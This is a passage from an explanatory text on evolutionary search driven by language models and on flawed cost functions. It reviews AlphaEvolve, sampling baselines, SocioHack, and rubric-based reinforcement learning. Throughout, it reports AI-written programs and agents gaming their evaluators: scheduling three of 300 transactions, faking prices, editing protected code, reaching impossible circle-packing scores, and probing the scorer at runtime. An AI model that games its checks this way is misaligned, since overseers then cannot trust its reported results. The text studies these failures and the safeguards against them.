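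Georgiev and colleagues note that other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove that good approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to code that calculates with encrypted data on Google's specialised chips. Some practical results are supported only by the company's own statements. For example, Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* attributes to Google DeepMind the claim that AlphaEvolve helped to improve the design of AI chips.

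Mathematical constructions suit this method because the score can match the intended objective almost exactly. Anyone with the list of guests and acquaintances can check the Ramsey result without trusting the program that produced it. But finding a score that guides the search can take work even in mathematics, as it did in the touching-cylinders problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months on this work.

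Researchers outside the company have built open systems on the same plan, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had equal budgets.

### Evolution compared with independent sampling

These results don't show how much evolution contributes. A language model might do as well if someone asked it for thousands of separate programs and kept the best, just as random search did surprisingly well on some of the Atari games.

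Oved, Pony and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They argue that earlier comparisons of evolution and independent sampling were unfair because they gave both methods the same number of programs. A prompt for evolution contains the parent program and part of the archive, while a prompt for independent sampling contains only the task. Generating each evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

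The team analysed 600 runs by OpenEvolve and two other systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They removed programs that had exploited the scoring code, then compared the best scores. The ranges below cover all three systems:

| Task | Lead of evolution, equal number of programs (GPT-5 mini) | Lead at equal tokens (GPT-5 mini) | Lead at equal tokens (another model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 31–33% | 23–28% | 17–26% |
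| Packing circles in a square | 2–4% | 1–4% | 1–7% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% | 15–25% |
| Sending data between cloud regions (CloudCast) | 2–6% | −1 to 5% | 53–59% |
| Scheduling requests to language-model servers | 0% | 0% | 6–15% |

The other model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's lead over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Evolution had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that repeated editing keeps improving solutions to that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

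Counting tokens changed these results less than the paper's title suggests. Evolution's average lead was only 9% with equal numbers of programs, and it fell to 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised its best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

The choice of model made a bigger difference. On the three tasks repeated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini. The comparison also favoured sampling. The team had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so it compared the methods at that budget, which was about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used, and evolution was still improving at that point. Independent sampling is a strong baseline that any claim for evolution should be tested against,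 but these results don't show that evolution is generally unnecessary.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared the two approaches slightly differently. Their parallel method made many separate edits to the same starting program, while their sequential methods kept adding recent results to the prompt. Given the same number of tokens, which approach did better depended on the task, the model and the details of the sequential method. For example, parallel editing did well at packing circles but badly at finding short routes through 100 cities.

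In the sequential runs, new candidates grew more alike, but forcing the population to stay diverse didn't reliably improve the results. The quality of the first 15 candidates was a better guide to how well a run would end. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the budget for parallel editing and started the sequential search from the best programs it found. This raised the final scores of three established systems by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget.

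### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Before Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, evolution's largest lead over independent sampling was in scheduling 300 transactions for the highest throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored about five times as well as the best independent sample, but it scheduled only three of the transactions, which the scoring code accepted. Once the team required all 300, the lead shrank to 2%.

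This exploit won in only three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs. But researchers usually report the best program from many runs, so one exploit can determine the result. Selection also spread the exploit within a run, as it spread measure H through the town's plans. In the worst case, the 69 best programs all used the same trick, and over a third of all candidates had the same inflated score. Independent sampling doesn't derive new programs from earlier ones, so an exploit can't spread this way, though anyone who keeps the highest-scoring program will still pick it.

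In 22 of 120 server-scheduling runs, the best program failed a basic check of the work done. One of these programs answered only 2% of requests. The team found no exploits in the circle-packing and Heilbronn runs, where the evaluators checked the submitted arrangements directly. In CloudCast, checking that all the data had arrived was not enough, because some programs also supplied false prices, which the simulator used to calculate their costs.

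*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports another missing check. A language model stores information about the text it has already processed. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for choosing which information to keep within a fixed limit. Two evolved programs kept everything and weren't penalized, because the evaluator never compared the amount kept with the limit. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and tested them again.

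A later program got an inflated score by changing code that was supposed to stay fixed. OpenEvolve let users mark which part of a program could change, but it didn't enforce the boundary or mention it in the default prompt. The researchers discarded the program and reported an earlier one.

### Packing 26 circles with a stronger model

Ishibashi and colleagues studied exploits in May 2026 with Vesper, a system that uses coding agents to write mutations. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and correct its mistakes before submitting. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, which included the evaluation code. The task was to maximize the sum of the radii of 26 circles placed without overlaps in a square with sides of length 1. The best human result was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358.

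In half of the settings, a second agent reviewed each program after scoring and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator. Vesper excluded the programs it flagged from becoming parents. The team also varied whether agents could look up the records of earlier attempts. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens, with two runs per setting:

| Model writing the programs | Records available | Exploit detection | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest raw score | Best valid score |
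|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Off | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Off | 742 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
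| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

With detection on, the raw scores already exclude flagged programs. With it off, the team treated any score above 3 as invalid.

A score of 10 billion is clearly impossible. The circles can't cover more area than the square, so the sum of their 26 radii can't exceed about 2.88. The cut-off at 3 therefore removes no valid solutions, but it would miss a program that scored 2.64 with slightly overlapping circles, if the evaluator accepted them.

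Ishibashi and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's results. When the model had no access to earlier records, its best valid score was 2.63599 whether or not detection was on. When it had access, its best valid score was lower with detection on. Reviewing also used up tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

Somewhat surprisingly, the exploits did little harm to the best valid score. Each island held at most five programs, and the leading fifth supplied 70% of the parents, so an exploit in first place would have been the parent of most new programs on its island. Migration could then have spread it to other islands. However, 30% of the parents still came from lower-ranked programs, and an agent that started from an exploit could write a valid solution instead. The search may also have found its best packing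 before the exploits took over. Even if detection doesn't raise the best valid score, it can save people from searching for that score among the exploits afterwards.

The paper also concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The difference was large, but the comparison covered only two models, one task and two runs per setting. The reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini throughout, so it might have overlooked tricks in programs written by the same model. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the weaker model never scored above 2.636 even with detection off. The paper reports no human check of the reviewer's decisions, so the exact rates of 7.8% and 16.6% are less certain than the fact that the stronger model produced exploits.

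What a model can access may matter as much as its ability. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where it returned code but could not explore the project. It wrote about 1,500 programs per run with no exploit detection, and the highest raw score was 2.541. The same model produced impossible scores when it worked as an agent alongside the evaluation code, but not when it only answered prompts. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that access was the cause.

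Access to the evaluator clearly mattered in an exploit that Sakarvadia and colleagues found in October 2026 while reading programs written with Gemini 3.5 Flash for the CloudCast task. The task is to write a program that plans cheap data transfers from the information provided. One program instead tried to find the evaluator's scoring functions while it was running, so that it could test several answers and return the best. Such a program would be useless to a cloud customer, who has no evaluator for it to use.

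The score in this version of CloudCast is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. The best genuine programs scored about 0.010, or a cost of about $99. Exploiting programs typically scored above 0.015, or a cost of less than about $66, so the team discarded every score above 0.015 after the search.

Unlike the limit of 3 for the circles, this threshold isn't based on a proof. It would reject a genuine breakthrough that cut the cost to $60 and accept an exploit that scored 0.012. Filtering after the search also can't undo the influence of any exploits that have already served as parents. The researchers could see where to look from the gap between 0.010 and 0.015, but they had to read the programs to learn which were genuine.

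### Searching simulated regulations for loopholes

A regulation can act like a cost function: it attaches rewards or penalties to measurable results, and its written rules may capture only part of its purpose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a benchmark for studying what happens when language models search for high-scoring strategies under such rules. In 32 of its 72 simulated settings, the researchers took a real regulation, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and checked whether a search would rediscover those loopholes.

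The model writing the strategies received the regulation and the scoring rules, but no instruction to look for loopholes. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the simulator. It translated each written plan into actions from a fixed list, used a written description of the setting to work out their effects, and calculated a score. Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a strategy exploited the same weakness that a real amendment had closed.

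The team compared four methods, giving each the same number of attempts. One-pass sampling wrote all its strategies without feedback. Repeated prompting added newly closed loopholes to the prompt after each round. Evolutionary prompting kept a population of strategies and used a language model for crossover and mutation. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model itself after each round.

Recall is the share of known amendments that at least one strategy matched, and precision is the share of strategies that matched any known amendment:

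| Method | Recall, 32 historical cases | Precision, historical cases | Recall, 20 synthetic cases | Recall, 20 fictional cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.8% | 84.3% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Evolution did no better than one-pass sampling on the historical cases, which is consistent with the GPT-5 mini results on programs. Reinforcement learning did best on the historical cases, but it had no such lead on the synthetic cases, in which the designers had planted loopholes, or on the fictional ones, which moved those cases to invented worlds. A model trained on the historical cases did much better on both the synthetic and fictional cases, and its best version beat the models trained directly on them by more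 than 15 percentage points.

The evolved strategies received the highest severity ratings on the historical cases, 2.9 out of 4 compared with 1.9 for reinforcement learning. But their average feasibility rating was only 1.9, compared with 2.8. Liu and colleagues think that many of them depended on institutional details the model had made up. A strategy that works only because the simulator accepts a nonexistent procedure exploits the simulator, so regulators would not need to guard against it.

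The judge was fairly reliable. It agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 strategy-amendment pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two people who labelled the pairs had agreed on only 83%, and a third settled the rest. Some of the judge's errors gave a strategy too much credit. Broad strategies can also raise recall quickly. For example, one plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its case.

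People also accepted 89.8% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions, but this check did not cover whether the consequences would be realistic. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of a mechanism and say the results do not measure real economic damage.

Another difficulty is that the historical loopholes are public. Liu and colleagues collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents, some of which may have been in the language models' training data. A model could then reproduce a loophole without working it out from the rules. One-pass sampling found more than half of the historical loopholes without feedback, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A capable model could also find many loopholes by reading the regulation.

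During the search, the system added a new rule against each successful loophole. To test whether this process would eventually stabilize, the team extended reinforcement learning from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical cases. The best scores stopped rising early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. In the cases on drug patents and credit cards, later strategies used the same method as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many of these rules banned the visible form of a strategy without changing what made it profitable.

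Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the search eventually found, possibly because a strategy that stays within the rules often avoids the penalty, whatever its size. Asking the model to review its own strategies was also unreliable, because it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average.

Liu and colleagues suggest that legislators could use such a search to test a regulation before it takes effect. The town could test its scoring rule in a similar way. If the search proposed measure H, the council would learn of the weakness before spending any money. Liu and colleagues stress that each proposed loophole is only a hypothesis that an expert needs to verify.

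## Why the cost function is rarely complete beforehand, and how it is revised

A council that searches its scoring rule for loopholes should expect to rewrite the rule. First drafts commonly fall short for four reasons: experts know things they have never stated, nobody can list every side effect, people learn which trade-offs they prefer by seeing options, and the search finds solutions that nobody imagined. How much each reason matters depends on the problem.

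### Four reasons, and how far each one holds

The expert who rejected the evolved rock layouts didn't need a rule to see that they were impossible, but the algorithm did. Some knowledge of this kind is very hard to put into words. Much of it is easy to state once a bad result has shown what was missing, but experts often leave it out because nobody knows to ask about it beforehand. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes a common pattern in which the researcher patches the function after a surprising result and the search then finds another exploit, as it did with Krcah's jumping creatures.

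Side effects are harder to deal with by asking. Lehman describes a robot that knocks over an expensive vase on the way to its destination. The cost function measured arrival correctly but had no penalty for knocking over the vase. The designer could add one, and then others for the lamp, the carpet and the cat, but Lehman calls listing every such harm often unrealistic and at best tedious. The list is short in most evolutionary robotics because the simulated rooms contain only walls and whatever the task requires. Since a robot can't break anything valuable there, its success is no evidence that it would be careful in an office.

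Trade-offs are different, because the missing preference may not exist yet. Suppose the council says it will spend 8 units, then sees on the Pareto front that a ninth would prevent six more injuries a year, and decides to spend 9. It couldn't have stated this preference earlier, because it had never had to compare the two plans. Seeing the plans first helps people who are unsure of their exchange rate, but it also lets others choose a rate that favours the plan they already liked. Writing the rate down beforehand makes this harder.

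The town could read through all 256 plans and has measure H in its own table, so solutions that nobody imagined are not a problem for it. They matter when the candidates are programs, shapes or networks, because nobody can read through all of those in advance. An unexpected solution is often what the designer hoped for, but it does harm when combined with one of the other gaps in the cost function, as happened with the 20-metre lens when nobody had set a limit on thickness.

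### Wiener's machine and Rittel and Webber's planners

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this problem early on. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns in its subtitle that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, Wiener describes a machine that plans a war game. If the rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), excerpted in The Marginalian (2019), describes a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance" without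 fully understanding how it will answer them.

Most genetic algorithms return a candidate that someone can examine before using it. The designer therefore doesn't have to get the cost function right in advance, as long as someone will notice that it was wrong and has the resources to revise it and run the search again.

Public planning often doesn't allow a second attempt. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) distinguish "tame" problems, which science can handle, from "wicked" ones, which include most questions of social policy. They argue that nobody can describe a policy problem definitively, and that a society whose members want different things has no undisputable public good. In their list of ten properties, reproduced by the arts and research group FoAM, a wicked problem has no stopping rule and no complete list of possible solutions, and every attempt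 to solve one is a "one-shot operation" with no room for trial and error.

A cost function is harder to revise when its results can't be undone. A town can't build a junction, count the injuries, correct its cost function and then get the old junction back, so it has to use a simulation to find the function's mistakes, and the simulation may leave out whatever would have revealed them. Lehman makes a similar point about robots, that a bad fitness function which only wastes time in a simulator could hurt someone if it were tried out among people.

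Rittel and Webber go further and say that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. This seems too strong for the town, because part of its problem is tame. Given the table and a budget of 10 units, the plan that prevents the most injuries is A with D, and nobody can reasonably dispute it. People can still dispute whether the town should count injuries, whose injuries to count, and why the budget is 10. Rittel and Webber themselves allow talk of "optimal solutions" if someone first imposes "severe qualifications". A cost function is a set of such qualifications, so how good its optimum is depends on how good those qualifications are.

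### Goals that a program can check exactly

Some goals seem clear enough to specify completely in advance. A program can check a packing of 26 circles in a square by testing all 325 pairs of circles for overlap and the 104 distances from the circles to the sides. No expert has unstated views about what counts as an overlap, and the packing has no side effects.

Even here the designer has decisions to make, such as whether to allow tiny overlaps between circles to account for rounding errors. If the evaluator allows an overlap of 0.0001, a program can add 0.00005 to every radius, which raises the total by 0.0013. That is more than the gap between AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 and the 2.63599 that a later system reached, so too loose a tolerance could produce a false record.

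A clear goal can also be a poor instruction for the search. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that AlphaEvolve did better on this problem when asked for a search program with a time limit than when asked directly for the best arrangement. When asked for a program, AlphaEvolve improved the starting points and the program together. The mathematical goal was the same in both cases, but experts needed experience with the system to find the better request.

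Another user wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few planes as possible. AlphaEvolve found easy solutions and then stalled, and a member of the development team thought the score did not guide the search. The user suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score better.

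Even when the goal is exact, mathematicians may also want simplicity and insight, which the score doesn't measure. A new record from a thousand-line program doesn't explain why the record is possible. Some users let a search continue after it had found a good answer, hoping for a simpler one.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

These cases come from the AlphaEvolve team's study of how people used its new interface. The team spent nine months developing the interface with colleagues, then gave it to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Over three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, on problems they chose themselves. The researchers analysed interviews, messages and experiment records.

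"Intentmaking" is a term for discovering, framing and refining a goal by working with the system. Its counterpart, "sensemaking", is working out what the results mean. A user describes a problem, looks at what the search produces, realises that the description was wrong or incomplete, and changes it. One study participant deliberately put little thought into the description, expecting it to be easier to look at the system's guess and correct it.

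The interface has three checks to catch mistakes before a search that may take days:

- **An assistant** turns a short description into a full problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, along with code that draws pictures of the candidates.
- **A test run** scores a program on the spot, so that the user can look at the numbers and pictures.
- **A critique agent**, which is a language model with a list of exploits that the developers had already seen, looks for openings to similar exploits.

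Users relied heavily on the test runs. The researchers say the critique agent was effective at finding common exploits before the search began, but that new ones still appeared often during it. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". This could give the evaluation function a false length, even though AlphaEvolve couldn't edit the function itself. One participant said that when the system seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The list of known exploits is based on what the developers learned from past failures, so it can't be relied on to catch a new kind.

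The study is good evidence that experts revise their specifications even in mathematics, where goals are unusually clear, but it is weaker evidence about why. In the examples it gives, the mathematicians mostly changed how they scored or presented a goal. The user with the planes, for example, kept the same goal of cutting every edge throughout. The researchers distinguish learning about the problem from learning how AlphaEvolve behaves, and much of the revision came from learning how AlphaEvolve behaves.

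The number of experiments is also hard to interpret. The participants had no strict limits on computing, and the interface made it easy to try an idea, so a high count may reflect easy restarts as much as faulty specifications. People who had to pay for each run might think longer beforehand.

The system's makers ran the study, chose what to report and helped the participants through a shared discussion channel. They did not compare users with and without the checks, so the study can't show how many exploits the critique agent prevented. They acknowledge that many of their tools were simple first attempts, that they have limited evidence that the tools work, and that the findings may not apply in fields where results are harder to verify.

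### How one scoring rule changed

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes one project in more detail and shows what the revisions were. The paper isn't independent evidence, because the user study cites it among its results.

A shape defined by equations can have singular points, where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove these points with a series of operations called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they use a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that falls after every blow-up and can't fall forever. They have such functions for ordinary numbers, but nobody has found a general one for number systems in which adding 1 to itself a prime number of times, such as three, gives 0.

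Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and used AlphaEvolve to evolve formulas that turned 26 measurements of each stage into a rank. He ran about eleven experiments, lasting from 3 hours to 2 days, and changed nearly every part of the scoring along the way:

| What the scoring used at first | What went wrong | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| The rank had to fall at every step | In these number systems, useful measurements can stay level or rise for several steps | The rank had to reach a new low at least once in every five steps |
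| Formulas could use signals that tracked elapsed time | Some formulas cheated by using them | Formulas received only measurements of the current stage |
| 84 varied test cases | The best formula solved 14 | 71 cases of one kind |
| Ranks could be any real numbers | A formula passed all 71 cases, but real numbers can fall forever | Ranks had to be whole numbers |
| The same 71 cases | A new formula passed them all, then failed on a case found with a language model | 100 cases, including the one it had failed |

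In the fourth row, a perfect score did not achieve the goal. A formula with real-valued ranks can meet the rule in every test and still not prove that the blow-ups stop, because real numbers can fall at every step without ending, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

The ban on time signals was hard to define. One signal the early formulas exploited was the number of traces left by earlier blow-ups. The later formulas still use measurements of such traces, and Bérczi defends this by arguing that real methods for removing singular points use them as a record of the past. A legitimate measurement can look much like one that merely tracks time, so a mathematician has to judge which is which.

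He also changed the scoring. In the last version, solving a case earned 2 points, while the penalty for any one failed case was always less than 1. Solving another case therefore improved the score more than reducing the penalty on a case that still failed.

After about four hours with the new tests, AlphaEvolve found a formula that passed all 100 cases. Bérczi only conjectures that it holds more widely, which is sensible because the previous formula also passed all its tests but failed on a case outside them. He calls revising the scoring and the tests the most time-consuming part of the project. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the changes he describes.

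### Letting a person do the selecting

All of this revision took place between searches, but other methods collect human judgements while the search is running. The simplest is interactive evolution, in which a person looks at each generation and picks the parents. The designer doesn't have to write a cost function, and the person can reject a candidate for a reason nobody thought of beforehand. Lehman suggests this method could reduce side effects and exploits.

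Judging candidates by hand takes a lot of human attention. Someone who judges 20 candidates in each of 50 generations makes 1,000 judgements, which takes nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Lehman, citing a 2001 paper by Takagi, says the work becomes monotonous and exhausting, a problem known as user fatigue. Tired people also judge less consistently, which adds noise to the selection. Sharing the work among many people reduces fatigue, but if half of them prefer calm pictures and half prefer busy ones, their choices may pull the population in opposite directions.

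Interactive evolution also fails when the important qualities aren't visible. People can see whether a picture is attractive, but they can't see how many injuries a road plan would prevent. In such cases, selection will favour whatever looks good. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug and wins approval from people who only glance at the room.

### Learning a score from comparisons

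To save attention, a designer can train a model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the score. People usually find it easier to say which of two candidates they prefer than to give each one a number. A common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

```
probability that x beats y  =  1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))
```

Here s(x) and s(y) are the learned scores of the two candidates. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The model can then score thousands of candidates that nobody has looked at.

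Learning the score from people's choices captures some of their unstated knowledge, because they don't have to explain those choices. But the model may learn the wrong explanation for them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey this problem in language model training, where such scores are standard. The scores often reward features that merely accompany good answers, such as length, neat formatting or an authoritative tone. Like ESP's Predictor, a learned score is also least reliable far from its data, and breeding from high scorers can move the population away from the candidates that people judged.

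Disagreement is another difficulty. If 60% of the council prefer one plan and 40% prefer the other, the model gives the first plan a lead of about 0.41, the same as if every councillor slightly preferred it. The first plan then wins every tournament between the two, so the minority's preference has no effect. Wang and colleagues describe methods that collect separate ratings for several qualities or use written checklists. These methods preserve more of what people want, but they take more work, and the designer must decide how to combine the parts.

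### Asking about trade-offs during the search

If the designer knows the objectives and is unsure only how much of one to trade for another, a few comparisons may be enough to settle it. In preference-guided multi-objective search, people choose which they prefer among some candidates from the current Pareto front, and the algorithm then concentrates on that part of the front.

For example, the town could ask the council to choose between A with D, which costs 10 units and prevents 35 injuries, and A with B, which costs 9 and prevents 32. If the council chooses the cheaper plan, it values a unit of money at more than 3 injuries. The town then offers A with B against B alone, which costs 5 units and prevents 18 injuries. If the council chooses A with B, it prefers preventing 14 more injuries to saving 4 units, so it values a unit at less than 3.5 injuries. A with B is the best of the eleven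 trade-offs for any value between 3 and 3.5 injuries per unit, so two questions are enough to find it.

That calculation assumes that every unit is worth the same number of prevented injuries, so, like a weighted sum, it can never pick some of the trade-offs. One of them is D with G, which costs 8 units and prevents 26 injuries. A council might have a good reason to want it, such as a grant that covers exactly 8 units. A more flexible model of preferences could allow for that, but it would require asking more questions.

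Asking the council for its preference too early can also misdirect the search. Suppose the best 9-unit plan found so far is E with G, which prevents 27 injuries. The council may reasonably prefer to spend 8 units and prevent 26. If the algorithm then searches only around 8 units, it may never find the 9-unit plan that prevents 32. However many questions the council answers, the search will still ignore any objective the front leaves out, such as which district the plan protects.

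### Changing the evaluator as the candidates change

Some designers retrain a learned score during the search, as ESP does with its Predictor, to keep it reliable as the candidates change. After each round, people compare some of the latest candidates, and the model learns from their answers before the next round. Bérczi did something similar by hand when he added a formula's failure to the tests. With retraining, people must keep supplying judgements for as long as the search runs. Each change to the scoring also makes the old scores out of date, so a program that uses elitism must rescore its best candidate. Even then, the new judgements may not keep up with the search, just as SocioHack's new rules didn't stop reworded loopholes.

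Some language-model researchers avoid paying for human judgements by having an AI system make the comparisons, and in some designs the model judges its own answers. Wang and colleagues warn that the evaluator and the model can then settle on the same shortcuts, with no outside check to correct them. They cite one project in which a model's self-generated scores often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that such systems still need preference data from people.

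Another approach is to improve the evaluator in competition with the candidates. Wang and colleagues' APO method alternates between improving the language model and training its evaluator against the model's latest answers, without new human labels at every step. A genetic algorithm can do this with two populations. For the parcel robot, one would contain controllers and the other rooms, and each room would score a point for every controller that failed to reach the door. As the controllers improved, selection would favour rooms that exposed their remaining weaknesses, including some that no designer would have thought to test.

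But every controller fails in a room with no route to the door. Such rooms would soon fill their population, and all the controllers would score zero, leaving no basis for selecting between them. The designer could instead give a room points only if some controllers succeed in it and others fail. That keeps the tests difficult but possible, although the rooms may still have little in common with the building where the robot will work.

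## Limiting the damage from a flawed cost function

Revising the cost function corrects only the mistakes that someone has noticed. Other safeguards are meant to limit the damage the search can do through the errors that remain. Lehman's 2019 paper describes where evolutionary computation needs such safeguards, using five problems that earlier researchers had listed for machine learning in general: side effects, reward hacking, measurements too expensive to use often, harm done while exploring, and situations that differ from training. The paper reports no experiments, and much of the evidence since then comes from reinforcement learning.

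### A measure kept out of selection

The simplest safeguard is to track a second metric that has no influence on which candidates breed. Suppose the town also uses ambulance call-outs, which measure H does not affect, to estimate how many injuries each plan prevents, but still selects plans by recorded injuries alone. In the earlier example, the average score rose as H spread through the population, while the average number of injuries prevented fell. The second estimate would have shown that fall, giving the town a reason to stop the search and go back to an earlier population.

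Stopping the search is not enough if the program then returns its best-scoring candidate, because A with H had the best score from the start. One candidate in a hundred can exploit the cost function while the population's average still looks good. The town should also check the leading plan, whose poor call-out figure would reveal the problem at once.

Designers often leave a measure out of the cost function because it takes too much work to apply to every candidate. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot. A person can test it accurately by measuring how dirty the carpet is before and after cleaning, which is practical for ten robots but not for ten thousand.

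The withheld measure must not share the score's errors, and it must be precise enough that a fall in it is good evidence of a real decline in quality. If true quality is constant and each reading has an independent random error, the next reading will be lower half the time. A designer can wait for several low readings in a row, but the search keeps exploiting the score in the meantime.

The withheld measure becomes more like a target each time the designer acts on it. Suppose the town runs 20 searches with different settings and keeps the plan with the best call-out figure. If all 20 plans are equally good and the figures have a standard error of 5 injuries, the winner will look about 9 injuries better than it is. Rewriting the cost function until the call-outs look right has a similar effect, since it favours any plan that lowers call-outs, whether or not it prevents injuries. Reporting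 only "pass" or "fail" slows this down, but 20 such results are still enough to pick out one alternative from a million. A designer who wants an unbiased final figure needs another measure, to be used once, after making all the choices.

### A weak and a strong evaluator compared

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a system is trained to maximize a score that looked reliable beforehand. They used reinforcement learning, so the results apply to genetic algorithms only by analogy. Their main language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. Another language model, the evaluator, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the evaluator judged the answer to meet.

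The team compared two evaluators and kept a panel of three stronger models, from different companies, out of training. Every 25 steps, they counted how many criteria the evaluator had newly credited but all three panel models rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| | Weak evaluator (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong evaluator (GPT-OSS-120B) |
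|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–82% | 92% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | 0.316 at the end, its highest |
| Change in overall quality judged without the rubric (7-point scale), medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
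| The same, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

By step 450, the medical model trained with the weak evaluator had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, while its training score was still rising. A designer watching HealthBench would have stopped training at about step 200. This is good evidence for keeping some measures out of training, although the team ran each setting only once. The share of rejected credit rose about as much when the team used the weak evaluator to train two larger medical models, with 14 and 32 billion weights.

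The evaluator agreed with the panel about four times in five, but this figure may overstate how usable it is. The figure came from the answers of an untrained model, and training then favoured answers that the evaluator overrated. The strong evaluator made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion, about a seventh as often.

The last two rows of the table show a different failure. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong evaluator to the original on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without the rubric. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and only about 9% to penalising faults. Mahmoud and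 colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational.

Despite this decline, the HealthBench score kept rising under the strong evaluator. HealthBench also consists mostly of criteria for what an answer should include.

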